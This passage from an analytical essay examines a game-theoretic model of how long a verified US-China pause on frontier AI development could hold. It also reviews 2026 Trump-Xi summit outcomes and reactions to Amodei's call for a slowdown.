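| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
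| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and needs no diffusion | Never possible |

Matched safety research helps an agreement last by making it worth more to each country. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this research cuts the remaining risk of catastrophe by about a third. Each country then has more to lose by cheating and is willing to pay for more monitoring.

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement does not fail at month 31.8. By then, a follower would need longer to catch up than the time left in the 36-month pause, so the leader would restart first, as planned, and the game no longer applies.

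The last row suggests that a deal between equals would be less stable than one between unequal rivals, which diplomats might not expect. A follower that matched the leader's computing power would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, even if it started six months behind. By this reasoning, an agreement is easier to police now, while America has a large advantage in chips, than it would be after China had closed the gap. But six months may overstate China's lag, since Moonshot's best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public closed ones in early December.

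Gan's monitoring cost covers only money and effort, and leaves out the risk Coe and Vaynman describe, that monitoring will expose secrets. If that risk raised the effective cost by about three-quarters, the agreement would be impossible from the start.

#### What is assumed

The model calculates how the catch-up time falls, but most of its inputs are assumptions. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan chose the rate at which chips multiply, the burden of monitoring and the values of the four outcomes, and admits that there is no evidence on how much countries value survival or control. He also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that response time shrinks too, and a secret advance equal to 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, the date moves earlier, to month 12.4.

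Being overtaken need not be decisive. In Gan's simulation, the leader still reaches the final stage of development first even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for 36 months, because a follower that has moved ahead has nobody to learn from. The example makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to disable its rival's programme.

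In this model, an agreement is possible only if governments fear a race enough to pay for inspectors, but not so much that they wouldn't retaliate against cheating. The values in the main example imply that a race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe. In the AI Futures Project's scenario the figure is about 80%, and a country that caught its rival cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research eventually makes a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable, and the agreement is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race carries a risk of only 28%, cooperation is barely worth the cost of inspection, and the agreement is possible for about three days.

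Gan also leaves out false alarms, which could make an agreement harder to keep, and repeated renewals, which could make it easier because a country that expects many more years of cooperation has more to lose by cheating. The finding that time runs out as chips accumulate is therefore much more reliable than the figure of 18.9 months.

### Nineteen months, five years, three decades

Plan A pauses frontier development for five years, from 2035 to 2040. That is more than three times as long as the agreement is possible in Gan's main example. Lengthening the pause doesn't help by itself. When Gan doubles the pause in his example to 72 months and assumes that AI develops half as fast, the agreement is possible until month 19.1, or month 27.8 with matched safety research.

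Plan A's open research and mutual inspections could still make monitoring much cheaper than Gan assumes. He suggests that negotiators could also require faster detection as the pause goes on, or schedule an earlier restart.

The rivals could also agree to freeze the world's computing power. Plan A lets it quadruple every year, the same rate as in Gan's example. If it stayed constant, the follower's catch-up time would stay constant too, unless better training methods shortened it. A freeze would do more than any other term to make the agreement last. But it would also be one of the terms that reduce output most, because it would limit the number of AI workers and therefore much of the growth that Plan A is designed to allow.

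A government that wanted to keep growth low would not mind that expense, but it would have difficulty finding a partner. In Gan's summary, the economist Scott Barrett argued in 2003 that environmental treaties work when their terms make joining and complying self-enforcing. No world government can compel a country to take part, so each country must do better inside the treaty than outside it, given what the others do. A safety agreement could pass this test if both sides feared a catastrophe enough. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5, of which 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from the money it saves by not developing AI.

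Suppose instead that the risk is 10% whether countries cooperate or race, so that an agreement does nothing for safety. Each country's gain falls to 0.6, while cheating becomes more tempting because it no longer adds to the danger. By Gan's formulas, monitoring would then be worthwhile only if the response window were longer than four years, but it is 12 months at most. Even this result overstates the case for an agreement, because it treats AI development purely as an expense and ignores the income that both countries would give up. Under explosive growth, that income would be far larger than the 0.6 gain.

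Outside penalties or payments could in principle make up for the loss, as they helped do under the Montreal Protocol, but tariffs would be far too weak to offset explosive growth. Thirty years is also 19 times as long as the period in which an agreement is possible in Gan's main example. Countries would have to renew a growth agreement repeatedly, each time with more chips in the world or larger gains for any country that left.

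### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Diplomacy has not yet gone far enough to test any of this. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommended an official dialogue on military AI that would build on a November 2024 agreement about AI in nuclear command and control.

By September 2026, concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit*, 2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications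 (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Washington also announced a dialogue on AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, without defining it. The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that neither leader had changed his position much since September.

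The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent reported the most specific result of the talks, that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). According to Voice of America (2026), no written statement released after the talks mentioned it. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a standard that no inspector could check.

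None of these understandings limits compute, requires chips to be counted or provides for inspections. The incident channel could still be useful to a later agreement. A country that saw signs of a secret training run would need a way to ask about them before it restarted its own programme. Otherwise, a mistaken accusation could end the pause.

### Reactions to the companies' call for a slowdown

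The largest AI companies' call for slower development that September showed how easily a rival can see restraint as an attack. In his essay, Amodei asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script (Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese experts interviewed by the state newspaper Global Times said that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused to stop both wanted to contain China (Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

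American politicians gave them some grounds for saying so. Qi quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. Bessent said that AI companies should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important.

Even without China, AI companies would have much to settle before they could slow down together, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). The companies have no common definition of a slower pace, which could mean a limit on capability, on research computing or on the share of computing that goes into new models. They would also need a way to check one another, and a government willing to lift the legal barriers to cooperation and bind any company that refused to join. Trump had shown no interest in this. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier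 AI companies have signed a statement calling for tools to pace AI development, but Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

Singer thinks China may reconsider its refusal as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. This is plausible, because China would have no reason to suspect an American trick if its own engineers discovered the danger. But an expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

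The chip export controls in Amodei's plan, along with better protection of company secrets, would give an agreement more time. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, and halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9 months. But these measures would also make China more likely to see the agreement as a way to keep it behind.

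#### Amodei's doubts

On 6 December, Amodei wrote that the United States should not pause AI development alone, and that the chance of China joining a global pause was "very low" but that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he also questioned whether such an agreement could last.

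He thinks a looser slowdown is more realistic. Democracies would regulate their own companies, limit chip exports and make it harder to train new models on the answers of existing ones. China would hold back because AI threatens the Communist Party's rule. The two reports differ on whether he expects this approach or a full pause to provide an extra year or two.

If rival governments each restrained AI for their own reasons, whatever the other did, the slowdown would need much less trust than a treaty, but it would last only as long as those reasons did. A government that feared AI might hold it back for some years, then change its view if AI proved useful for surveillance, or if growth elsewhere made caution seem more dangerous than the technology.
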